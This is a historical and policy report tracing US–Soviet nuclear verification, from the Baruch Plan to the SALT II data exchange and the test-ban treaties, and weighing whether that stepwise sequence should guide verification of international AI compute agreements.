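# From Data Exchange to On-Site Inspection: The US–Soviet Sequence as a Model for AI Agreements

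## What verification measures do, and the claim that they must come in order

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. When the United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range nuclear missiles by treaty, in 1972, they could verify compliance with little except satellites, radar and other sensors that worked from outside the other's territory. By the end of 1994, Washington and Moscow were exchanging detailed lists of their missiles, notifying each other when missiles moved, admitting inspectors to their bases and letting the other side's staff live outside a missile factory. Since the early 2020s, several researchers have taken this history as a model for agreements on artificial intelligence, where governments would again have to check work that a rival does out of sight. How well the model fits depends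 on what the measures do and on what people mean by saying they must come in a certain order.

A country that limits its own weapons in return for a rival's promise is worse off if the rival cheats. Woolf (2010), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, sets out three aims for a verification system. It should detect violations in time. It should also deter them, because a government that expects to be caught has to consider the consequences and pay for concealment, and may have less trust in a weapon it has to hide. Finally, it should reassure both sides while they comply, by giving each a steady view of the other's forces. Woolf reports that, after 15 years of practice, many analysts thought this reassurance was the main reason to keep the system going.

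During the 1970s, American officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to offset it. The Reagan administration found that too lax and asked for "effective verification", which also covered small violations that mattered only politically, though the two standards were much alike as described in Senate testimony. Both reflect the fear of breakout, a fast move past an agreed limit before the other side can detect it and respond. For example, a missile built for several warheads may carry fewer to satisfy a treaty, and its owner could later put more back on. Ifft (2014), drawing on a career in the American delegations to these talks, pointed out in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* that no treaty had ever limited the warheads in storage, which are small and easy to hide.

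Evidence alone rarely settles whether a state has complied with a treaty. In *Verification*, a 1985 book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Allan Krass gives the example of a treaty that forbids raising a missile's throw-weight (the load it can carry) by more than 5 per cent. Monitoring might establish a change of that size with only 50 per cent confidence, and someone then has to decide whether to accuse the other side. That decision is political, and so is the amount of evidence a government wants. In 2002, when relations were good, the Bush administration signed a warhead treaty with Russia that had no detailed verification measures, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading it.

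### Five measures

Remote observation means watching from outside a country's territory, mainly by satellite, radar and seismic sensors. Treaties call it "national technical means". If one side blows up a missile silo to meet a limit, the other can confirm the destruction from satellite photographs. The United States and the Soviet Union would have flown the satellites without any treaty, to gather ordinary intelligence, so the measure required little of the observed side beyond not interfering with them. Remote observation works poorly for anything under a roof or inside a casing. A photograph of a silo field shows the number of launchers, but not how many warheads each missile carries or how many more missiles are in a warehouse.

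Data exchange fills some of that gap. Each side formally declares what it has and where, such as how many missiles of each type are at each base, and the other side can check the declaration. The declaration commits the owner to a figure, even for items that cameras cannot reach, and gives both sides a baseline for counting later changes. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that even a false declaration helps, because a detailed lie is easier to expose. If Russia reports its missiles base by base, a visit to one base can show the report to be wrong, whereas the other side could not disprove a false national total until it knew most of the bases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, checks whether a state's declaration is correct and whether it is complete, which is harder.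 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies both tests to AI.

A declaration starts going out of date soon after it is made. Notifications, which are required messages telling the other side of a planned or completed event, keep it current. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range missiles, each side had to notify the other when it moved a missile from one declared facility to another, or when its mobile missiles left base on a dispersal exercise. If a satellite photograph showed a missile in the wrong place and the other side had received no notification of the move, it had a reason to ask questions. Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists, in NPR's *For the first time in decades...* (2026), put the number of notifications under New START, the last of these treaties, at more than 25,000 in 15 years.

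All of this still depends on the owner's word about things that satellites cannot show. On-site inspection lets staff from the other side or an international body check a site in person. START let inspectors arrive at short notice, pick a deployed missile and confirm that it carried no more warheads than declared. The methods were mostly simple. Baker describes inspectors looking, counting and using tape measures, and Ifft mentions hand-held neutron detectors, which showed whether an object was a nuclear warhead. But inspections are temporary, and New START allowed each side only 18 a year.

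Continuous monitoring, a permanent presence of people or instruments at a site, covers the time between visits. American monitors spent 21 years at the gate of the missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, without going inside. They checked whatever came out that was large enough to hold a banned missile, using an X-ray scanner when measuring was not enough. Ifft counts more than 100,000 inspections of road vehicles there, or at least 13 a day, and more than 11,000 of railcars. Occasional visits could not have shown that no banned missile left between them. Monitoring a gate cannot detect a secret factory somewhere else, however. To find one, a government has to go back to satellites, spies and whistleblowers, or to a "challenge" inspection of a place the other side never declared, which governments have very seldom used.

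In this order, each measure seems more intrusive than the last, meaning that it gives the other side more access and so more sensitive information. Krass doubted that the ranking was so firm. Diplomats called satellites non-intrusive because nobody crossed a border, but a householder would hardly say the same of neighbours who photographed his garden from the air, listened to his telephone and questioned his guests, even if they never set foot on his land. Krass concluded that intrusiveness "has been and is likely to remain in the eye of the beholder". If he is right, the order reflects what governments had become willing to tolerate at least as much as how many secrets each measure gave away.

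### The dates

Woolf's account gives the order in which the two countries took up the measures.

| Date | Agreement | What changed in verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) | Each side accepts the other's remote observation and promises not to interfere with it |
| 1979 | SALT II, signed but never in force | First simple exchange of weapon numbers |
| 1986 | Stockholm agreement on military activity in Europe | Data on military exercises, with observers and inspections |
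| 1987 | INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Treaty | Detailed data, notifications, on-site inspection and continuous monitoring on US and Soviet soil |
| Signed 1991, in force December 1994 | START I (Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) | The INF measures, enlarged, for long-range missiles |
| 5 February 2026 | Expiry of New START, in force since 2011 | No treaty provides for data exchange, notification or inspection of long-range forces |

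The changes in the last row took place over several years. Inspections under New START stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). In August 2026 the Moscow newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no successor treaty and no dialogue on one. Both countries still have their satellites, so their means of verification are roughly those of 1972, but there are no longer any limits to verify.

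### What an AI agreement might limit

An AI agreement would need something to count, and the usual candidate is compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A frontier training run, which produces one of the most capable AI models of its day, occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and forbids anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities. These limits are severe, since training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>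 FLOP (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*), twenty times the level at which the treaty would ban training. Belfield describes 10<sup>26</sup> as the level at which governments had by then begun to ask for extra scrutiny.

Governments worry about what a model can do, and a treaty could limit that directly. One of Baker's examples is a rule that training must stop once a model's skill at cyberattack reaches a set level on an objective test. Belfield explains that regulators focus on compute instead because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then someone may have stolen or misused it.

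Any of these limits would need checking for the same reason as a missile limit: each government would fear that the other was running a secret project. Scher and colleagues start their design from the assumption that the parties have little trust in each other. A hidden training run that finished before anyone noticed would be breakout. Chips are expensive physical objects made by very few firms, so inspectors could count them much as they counted missiles. Dangerous capabilities would be harder to verify. Missile verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable method exists for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

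### Three claims about the order

The step-by-step model is the view that each verification measure builds the trust and practice needed for a more intrusive one. People who apply it to AI often don't distinguish between a claim about what happened between the US and the Soviet Union, a claim about why it happened, and advice.

The descriptive claim is that US–Soviet verification deepened in steps. Krass saw a "slow but steady increase" in 1985, before the INF Treaty, though the trend was clearest in three treaties still under negotiation. One awkward case is the Antarctic Treaty, which allowed on-site inspection in 1959, thirteen years before SALT I. According to Woolf, the treaty permitted only peaceful scientific stations, so inspectors would learn about military forces only if someone was already cheating. The claim therefore has to be limited to inspection of armed forces at home. The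 four sections on the years from 1946 to 1994 test it.

The causal claim, that each step made the next one possible, is harder to support. Baker finds that all the strongest nuclear verification systems succeeded weaker ones: the superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones, and IAEA inspection began with research reactors and spread to all of a state's nuclear facilities. A limited system is said to set legal precedents and let officials learn, while the stakes are low, that they can tolerate the drawbacks. This is plausible, but it rests on a handful of systems, and the earlier ones did not necessarily cause the later ones. Baker also describes a case that suggests a different cause. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite IAEA inspections, and the shock of that failure drove governments to strengthen them. In *The politics of verification*,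 a chapter of SIPRI's 1985 book, Krass judged it far more likely that political shifts elsewhere would change attitudes to verification than that progress in verification would change the politics. If he was right, the early steps may have been only what the politics of their day allowed, and a government could go straight to inspection once the politics changed. The section on why inspection deepened, and why it ended by 2026, takes up this dispute.

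The prescriptive claim is that AI agreements should copy the US–Soviet order. Belfield comes close to this, describing a path in which companies first notify their government of large training runs, then auditors of the largest data centres receive usage reports, and regulators may eventually carry out inspections. Belfield calls the path to international institutions "incremental, iterative and moderate" and says building them may take years or decades. Baker also recommends starting early with a limited system, but would give it the legal authority to close its gaps quickly when the political will arrives, and so does not assume that it must expand slowly.

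Someone could accept the causal claim about missiles and still reject the prescriptive claim about AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical checks that do not exist yet, which would put inspection near the start of the sequence instead of the end. Scher and colleagues include a staged build-up in their draft treaty, but they warn that the longer an arrangement is delayed, the more likely it is that developments will rule out robust monitoring altogether. This report tests the prescriptive claim in the sections on the proposals of 2021 to 2025, on what governments and companies have agreed in 2026, and on whether there is time to go step by step.

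## 1946 to 1971: inspection was proposed first and refused

The first American plan for controlling nuclear weapons began with the most intrusive measures. Bernard Baruch, a longtime presidential adviser, presented it on 14 June 1946 to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a twelve-country body responsible for keeping atomic energy peaceful. Only the United States had the bomb at the time. Washington and Moscow did not agree to inspect each other's missile bases until 41 years later, and they reached their first nuclear agreements by leaving inspection out.

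### Control first or ban first

In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic work that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an earlier American study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, had warned that inspection alone could not provide an adequate safeguard while governments went on developing atomic energy as they liked. If the Authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, an inspector who found a government running one would not have to work out what it was for.

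Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was operating effectively and punishments for violators were fixed. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto a punishment, because there would be no time to argue. Baruch said a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The plan would take effect in stages, but one of the Authority's earliest tasks was to survey the world's uranium and thorium, with free access for its staff. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to admit foreign surveyors while the United States still had its bombs.

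Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a draft convention that put disarmament first. Under its terms, which he later read out at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), states would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons and would destroy all stocks within three months. The draft had no provision for inspection. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* quotes President Truman's refusal to "throw away our gun" until he could be certain that no other country could build one.

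Each government had good reason to suspect a trap in the order of steps the other proposed. The United States was demobilising its army and, according to Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), tried to use the bomb as a substitute for large numbers of troops. Under Gromyko's draft it would have lost the bomb in three months, with no way to find out whether anyone else was building one. Stalin had already started a crash programme in August 1945.

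At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko argued that the American plan sought a monopoly for one country and put off the ban indefinitely, since a full control system would take time to work out even if the talks went well. Losing the veto was a further danger, because the Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted. Ten members of the Commission had voted for Baruch's proposals in December 1946, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

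Krass's chapter for SIPRI describes the same quarrel continuing into the late 1950s. The Soviet ambassador Tsarapkin compared the American approach to arguing over how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass writes that an American could answer that there is no point in shooting the bear until you know the skin will keep. But the Soviet side had a point, because once two governments have agreed on the goal, both have an interest in finding a workable way to check it, whereas a search for perfect checks can go on forever.

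### Open Skies

In the spring of 1955 the Soviet Union moved a long way towards the American order, in which inspection came first. Its proposal of 10 May would have put international control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields during the first stage of disarmament, to give warning of any build-up for a surprise attack. James Wadsworth, the American delegate, welcomed the proposal and said that Moscow had "reversed its line". A week later the United States broke off the talks, against Soviet wishes, and it later withdrew its earlier positions.

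That July, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower made a different offer, called Open Skies. Each country would give the other complete blueprints of its military establishments and let the other's aircraft photograph its territory freely. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the plan as espionage.

The charge was partly right. American leaders did fear a surprise attack, and Krass thinks the offer was a sincere attempt to reduce that fear. He also cites documents showing that by 1955 the United States had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces, and that the main thing it lacked was accurate target locations. Photographs taken under Open Skies would have supplied them. The Soviet Union had weaker forces and could not have made comparable use of its own photographs of the United States.

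In 1961 the two governments signed a statement of agreed principles for disarmament but immediately disagreed about what inspectors could look at. John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser, said inspectors must be able to confirm that the forces each side kept did not exceed the agreed levels. Deputy Foreign Minister Valerian Zorin answered that Moscow would accept the strictest control over disarmament but no control over armaments. On his terms an inspector could watch a hundred missiles being scrapped but could not count the ones that remained, so hidden missiles would go undetected.

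### How many inspections for a test ban

A ban on nuclear tests looked more feasible, because explosions can be detected from a distance. In the summer of 1958, scientists from eight Western and Eastern bloc countries met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts to decide whether instruments could detect violations of a ban. They recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. Staff at the posts would record seismic waves, sound, radio signals and radioactive debris, and inspectors would visit the site of any tremor the instruments could not identify.

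New data soon undermined the conclusion. The experts had relied heavily on a single underground explosion, and American tests that autumn showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. American scientists then pointed out that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that the effect was real but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a ban used the assumptions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed how hard decoupling would be.

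The argument therefore turned to the number of on-site inspections. The United States at first wanted the right to inspect every unidentified event. It then asked for a fraction of them, then for 20 a year, then for between 10 and 20, then for eight. By early 1963 it was asking for seven and was privately willing to accept six. The Soviet Union raised its offer from none to three and did not go higher. It also suggested "black boxes", unmanned seismic stations on its own territory that foreign scientists could visit for maintenance, but the United States did not accept them.

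Seismology could not settle whether three or seven inspections a year was right. It could estimate how many tremors a year would stay unexplained, but not how large a chance of being caught would deter a government from testing. If 70 tremors a year were unexplained, to take an invented figure, three inspections of tremors picked at random would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding a single hidden test, and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. Inspectors would do better than this by choosing the most suspicious tremors, and a government planning a series of tests would run the risk each time. How much doubt to accept was still a political choice. Soviet negotiators had said so all along, while the Americans insisted that the number was technical. Daley expects the same dispute over AI agreements, about how large an undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect and with what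 probability.

The two sides were also further apart than four inspections, since they had not agreed on procedures or on treaty language.

### Agreement without access

In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow set aside the question of underground tests and finished a treaty in ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Tests in those places could be detected from outside the testing country. Aircraft had picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb in 1949, and the sound of an underwater explosion carries across an ocean. Each party relied on its own instruments, with no control posts or inspectors. Underground tests stayed legal as long as their debris did not cross a border, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued them.

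Meanwhile, satellites were making it possible to do the same for missiles. The United States photographed the Soviet Union from U-2 spy planes until Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. That August, it recovered the first film from a reconnaissance satellite, and that one mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The United States no longer needed Soviet consent to get much of what Eisenhower had asked for in 1955. The Soviet Union first denounced satellite photography as illegal spying, but it dropped the objection in 1963, a year after it started flying its own reconnaissance satellites.

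Krass attributes much of the later American flexibility on inspection to these improvements in remote observation. The two countries could now check limits on silos or large submarines without sending inspectors, so the Soviet refusal to admit them no longer ruled out such limits. SALT I could therefore limit missile launchers in 1972 and protect the satellites used to count them. Cameras still could not photograph the inside of buildings, so negotiators had a reason to choose limits that photographs could verify.

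Measures for communicating in a crisis also required no access. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive. The hotline agreement of 20 June 1963 set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow for emergencies. Each government had to keep its end working and promptly deliver messages from the other's leader to its own, but neither had to tell the other anything.

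The Accidents Measures Agreement, signed on 30 September 1971, created the first such duties. Each party had to notify the other at once of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. It also had to report unidentified objects that its missile-warning systems detected, or signs of interference with those systems, if these could create the same risk. Each party had to announce in advance any planned missile launch that would go beyond its territory in the other's direction. The parties were to use the hotline for urgent messages. The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 is a measure of this kind.

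Notification therefore came before data exchange, although a simple sequence of measures would put it after. Neither side had declared how many missiles it possessed, and the agreement gave no right to check a report. It could still work because a government whose weapon had gone off by accident would badly want the other side to know it was not an attack. The agreement did not require either side to give up a weapon or reveal where one was. Notifications of missile movements in later treaties, by contrast, needed a declared list to update.

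### Whether the order killed the talks

The evidence from 1946 is against the view that the United States asked for too much access too soon and that a more modest opening proposal might have led to progress. The cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Soviet officials could offer inspection when it suited them. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser, complained that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, because the Americans were attacking the Soviet plan for having none. Stalin agreed two days later.

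He did not halt the bomb programme, however, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The Americans were hardly more committed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that by mid-1946, around the time Baruch spoke, the administration had lost whatever hope it had, and they call the failure "overdetermined". Their account relies mostly on American sources, because historians have written less about the Soviet side, but the cables support the same conclusion.

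The events of 1955 also suggest that inspection was not the real obstacle, since the United States left the talks a week after the Soviet Union accepted control posts in the first stage. Many people believed that Washington expected Moscow to reject Open Skies. Krass reports that one historian called such proposals "onus-shifting", meaning that a government makes an offer it knows the other side will refuse so that it can shift the blame. He cites a tally of 20 American and six Soviet proposals with some intrusive measure from 1960 to 1980, but warns that it does not show how many were meant seriously.

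The test-ban talks are the strongest evidence that inspection blocked agreements. The two governments could not agree on a complete ban, but they agreed within days on a partial one once neither had to admit inspectors. The partial treaty still allowed underground testing, which suited weapons designers on both sides, so the dispute over three or seven inspections a year may have spared the designers a ban they did not want. Inspection probably kept underground tests out of the ban, but it is hard to believe that a quota of five would have brought them in.

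These failures don't show that inspection had to wait for smaller steps. In 1946 and 1955 the Soviet Union was the weaker power, and an inspector's report would have been more useful to an American attacker than to a Soviet one. If that was the main obstacle, the balance of forces had to change, and a decade of exchanging data would not have changed it. The stronger side also has a reason to refuse. Daley argues that a country expecting a large and lasting lead in AI would have little incentive to accept monitoring that weakened its advantage, much as the United States would not give up its bombs on trust in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe point to a difference that could make the problem worse for AI. The value of more nuclear weapons levels off once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, but they saw no obvious point at which a lead in AI would stop being valuable.

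## 1972 to 1979: satellites, then the first declared numbers

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles. The Interim Agreement froze long-range missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a fuller agreement. Neither agreement allowed on-site inspection. The State Department's history, in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, describes intensive research beforehand into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory.

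### A right to watch

Under Article V of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), each party would check on the other by remote observation. Neither would interfere with the other's satellites and sensors or use deliberate concealment to impede the checks. The ABM Treaty has the same wording (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library copy). Until then, the Soviet Union had merely stopped objecting to satellites, but from 1972, blinding an American satellite that was counting Soviet silos would have broken a treaty.

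The promise about concealment was the more demanding one, because it restricted what a country did on its own land. But neither side had to change its existing construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep the roof, but a new cover meant to hide them would be a violation. Whether a new cover broke the promise therefore depended on the builder's intent, which a photograph does not show. Six days before the signing, the American delegation stressed in a formal statement that the article applied to submarines at their berths and in fitting-out yards.

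The ABM Treaty provided for a Standing Consultative Commission to handle doubtful cases, and the two governments established it that December. Delegates could ask about anything detected by satellite, volunteer information and, as the non-profit organisation NTI notes, work out procedures for dismantling old weapons. The Interim Agreement also required each side to notify the other when it dismantled old launchers to make room for new ones. The commission could not impose sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A government dissatisfied with an answer could protest, retaliate or leave the treaty.

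### Limits that a photograph could check

The Interim Agreement banned the construction of new fixed land-based launchers from starting after 1 July 1972. It capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Satellites could count both kinds, because digging a silo is slow and hard to hide and a missile submarine has to come into port. The agreement gives no total for land-based launchers and didn't need one, because each side expected to see any new digging. The submarine figures were negotiated ceilings, and neither government formally declared what it owned.

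The agreement was silent or vague on what satellites could not monitor well. The United States wanted to ban mobile land-based missile launchers, which can be hidden in sheds. It withdrew the proposal to get the agreement finished, then declared, without Soviet consent, that deploying such launchers would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The two sides also could not agree on what counted as a heavy missile, although they had promised not to convert silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones.

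Warheads were the largest omission. By 1972 the United States was fitting missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that fly to separate targets. In *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey (1987) gives the usual explanation, that nobody could count warheads without the on-site inspection that Moscow refused.

Krass's chapter for SIPRI cites Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, who wrote that Nixon had told the delegation to "raise the flag of on-site inspection" if the Soviet side proposed a ban on MIRVs. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets were unlikely to accept this condition. The United States was ahead in MIRVs at the time, so a demand that Moscow would refuse also protected the American lead. Both sides then added warheads without adding launchers. By June 1979, the United States had 1,046 missile launchers that counted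 as MIRVed, and the Soviet Union had 752.

### Counting what cameras cannot see

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It capped each side's launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981, of which up to 1,200 could be launchers for MIRVed missiles. The negotiators needed a way to count MIRVed missiles without looking inside them, so they counted them by type rather than individually (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

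Each side could follow the other's flight tests by radar and radio. If one missile of a type had flown with two or more separately aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, including any that carried only one. Similarly, once a launcher had fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of its type counted. An analyst could therefore count MIRVed launchers from photographs by recognising their type. The Soviet SS-19, for example, had flown both with one warhead and with several, so every SS-19 silo counted as MIRVed. The treaty also counted every silo in two Soviet areas, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRVed, whatever missile it held. Counting by type led to some overcounting, since the total did not fall when a government put single warheads on some missiles of a MIRVed type.

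SALT II limited each type of land-based missile to the largest number of warheads it had carried in a flight test. That meant four for the Soviet SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. The American Minuteman III had flown with seven, but the United States committed to keeping it at three. Because a missile could rehearse releasing more warheads than it carried, the treaty counted every aiming and release manoeuvre in a test as a warhead, even if nothing was released. Remote observation could check the count during a flight test, but not on a missile in its silo. A government might, however, hesitate to rely on a load it had never tested.

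Some weapons looked too much alike for any counting rule to help. The Soviet Union had 31 tanker aircraft of the same make as its Myasishchev heavy bombers. SALT II gave it six months to add "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to the other side's satellites which showed that the tankers could not do a bomber's job. Any launcher that either side later built or converted had to show from the outside whether it was for MIRVed missiles. SALT I had only required governments not to hide their weapons, but SALT II also required them to alter some so that the other side could recognise them. Dewey objects that a government could also use such features to mislead.

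SALT II also expanded the 1971 requirement to give notice of missile launches. The 1971 rule covered only missiles flying beyond a country's own territory towards the other party. SALT II added any launch that put two or more long-range missiles in flight at once. A single test that stayed over home territory still needed no notice, which probably suited the Soviet Union because it had more territory to test over.

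The last addition concerned test data. A missile under test radios measurements, called telemetry, back to its makers, and the other side can listen in. SALT II allowed each party only one new type of light land-based missile. A missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent from those already tested. Krass used this kind of limit to show how little certainty monitoring could offer. Telemetry was one of the few sources of data on launch weight and throw-weight. The treaty let each side encrypt it except where encryption impeded verification, but did not define what counted as impeding.

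### The first declared numbers

The two delegations also signed a data base of agreed figures for November 1978, and each then declared its forces as of the day of signing.

| Declared on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers of land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| – of which counted as MIRVed | 550 | 608 |
| Launchers of submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
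| – of which counted as MIRVed | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Launchers and bombers together (sum) | 2,283 | 2,504 |

American satellites had been photographing Soviet silos and submarines for years, so Washington probably learned little from the figures that it could not estimate. The figures were still useful, first as a starting point for cuts. By these numbers, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap 254 launchers or bombers to reach 2,250, and the United States 33. Dewey uses the SS-20, a shorter-range Soviet missile, to show what can go wrong without an agreed starting number. If the West believed that Moscow had 440 launchers when it had 800, a cut by half would leave 400, not the 220 the West expected.

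The two sides also had to agree on what to count before they could write the figures down. They included mothballed bombers but not 177 partly dismantled American launchers for the old Atlas and Titan I missiles. In 1961 Zorin had refused any control over the weapons a country kept, but in 1979 the chief Soviet delegate signed a list of them for SALT II. Dewey overlooked this when he complained in 1987 that Moscow never released data on its weapons and merely accepted or rejected Western figures, though his complaint may be fair as a general description.

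The SALT II data exchange was still limited. The figures were national totals without a breakdown by base, a kind of declaration that Baker considers hard to disprove. START I later required locations. The number of Soviet land-based launchers counted as MIRVed rose by 32 between the two dates on the documents, which were less than eight months apart. Each side was supposed to report such changes at every regular session of the commission, but SALT II never came into force, so neither government had a legal duty to keep the list up to date.

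### Observers before numbers

Five years before SALT II, the two governments agreed to exchange data about their nuclear tests, which were more secret than their silos. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons (the force of 150,000 tons of TNT). Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the ministries in Moscow first wanted a sliding quota, with one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. The delegation dropped the idea, partly because it would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept. The limit they adopted, like the limits on silos, was easy to check.

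Under the treaty's protocol, each side would give the other the boundaries and geology of its test sites, the location of each test after it took place, and the true yield of two tests in each area for calibration. Geology matters because the same explosion produces a stronger seismic signal in granite than in sediment. The White House release in the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976) called this the first time the two countries would give each other data on their weapons tests.

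The treaty left out explosions for civil engineering. The Soviet Union was using nuclear charges to stimulate gas wells and hollow out storage caverns, and carried out 124 such explosions between 1965 and 1988. The United States had given up such explosions after 1973, so the talks on a second treaty were in effect about Soviet ones. Nobody can tell a peaceful nuclear device from a weapon by its blast. Groups of explosions were a particular problem because distant seismometers register blasts a few seconds apart as a single total, which could have hidden an illegal test.

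The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed by the two leaders on 28 May 1976, dealt with this by tying access to yield. Each side had to give advance information on the purpose, place, date and rock of every explosion, and more for larger ones. Observers could attend explosions of between 100 and 150 kilotons if both sides thought it useful, and had a right to attend group explosions totalling more than 150. At those group explosions, they could lower a sensor into the hole beside each charge and calculate its yield from the speed of the shock wave. They could also examine rock cores and, above 500 kilotons, set up their own seismometers. They could not see the device or learn anything about its design. At the observers' request, host staff took photographs with instant cameras the observers had brought, and each side kept a copy. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty similarly sets stricter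 duties above each compute threshold.

The White House release called on-site observation an arrangement that the Soviet Union had "never before permitted on its soil". Moscow accepted it before the two sides had exchanged any list of missiles, because it wanted to keep its engineering programme. It also conceded little, since observers would go only to scattered work sites away from the weapons test ranges, and only when Moscow chose to set off a large group of explosions. Timerbaev writes that most of the Soviet peaceful explosions were small and that some reached 80 to 140 kilotons, so few if any would have given the United States the right to send observers.

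Neither treaty entered into force until 11 December 1990. The US Senate would not approve them on their original terms. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* records that the Senate received them for approval in June 1990, the month the two governments signed new, more intrusive protocols. In the meantime the two sides observed the 150-kiloton limit informally, though not perfectly. Timerbaev notes that a 1988 explosion at the Nevada test site, part of a joint monitoring experiment, reached 180 kilotons.

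The dates do not fit a clean sequence. The two countries signed agreements on notification in 1971, test-site data in 1974, observers in 1976 and totals for missile forces in 1979. But the 1974 and 1976 agreements entered into force only after the INF Treaty had put inspectors at missile bases. The 1976 provision for observers cannot have grown out of experience with declared missile numbers, because neither side had yet declared any. It did not lead to inspectors in SALT II either, since that treaty provided for none. Moscow seems to have decided what to accept based on what it was protecting, and it was readier to admit Americans to a gas field than to a missile base.

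### What remote observation could settle

Monitoring and questioning worked fairly well in the first years. Both governments raised questions about SALT I in the commission. According to the American government's account, which the Danish website Fredsakademiet reproduces, every Soviet activity that the United States questioned either stopped or had a satisfactory explanation. Not every suspicion reached the commission. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* describes a procedure in which a working group reported possible violations to the president, who decided whether to raise them.

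Underground tests caused longer arguments. Between 1976 and 1985 the United States sent Moscow 13 inquiries about explosions that seemed to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, and the Soviet Union sent Washington eight. Timerbaev attributes many of these inquiries to geology. The hard rock of the Semipalatinsk test site, in Kazakhstan, gave a stronger signal than an equal explosion in Nevada, so Soviet tests within the limit could appear to exceed it.

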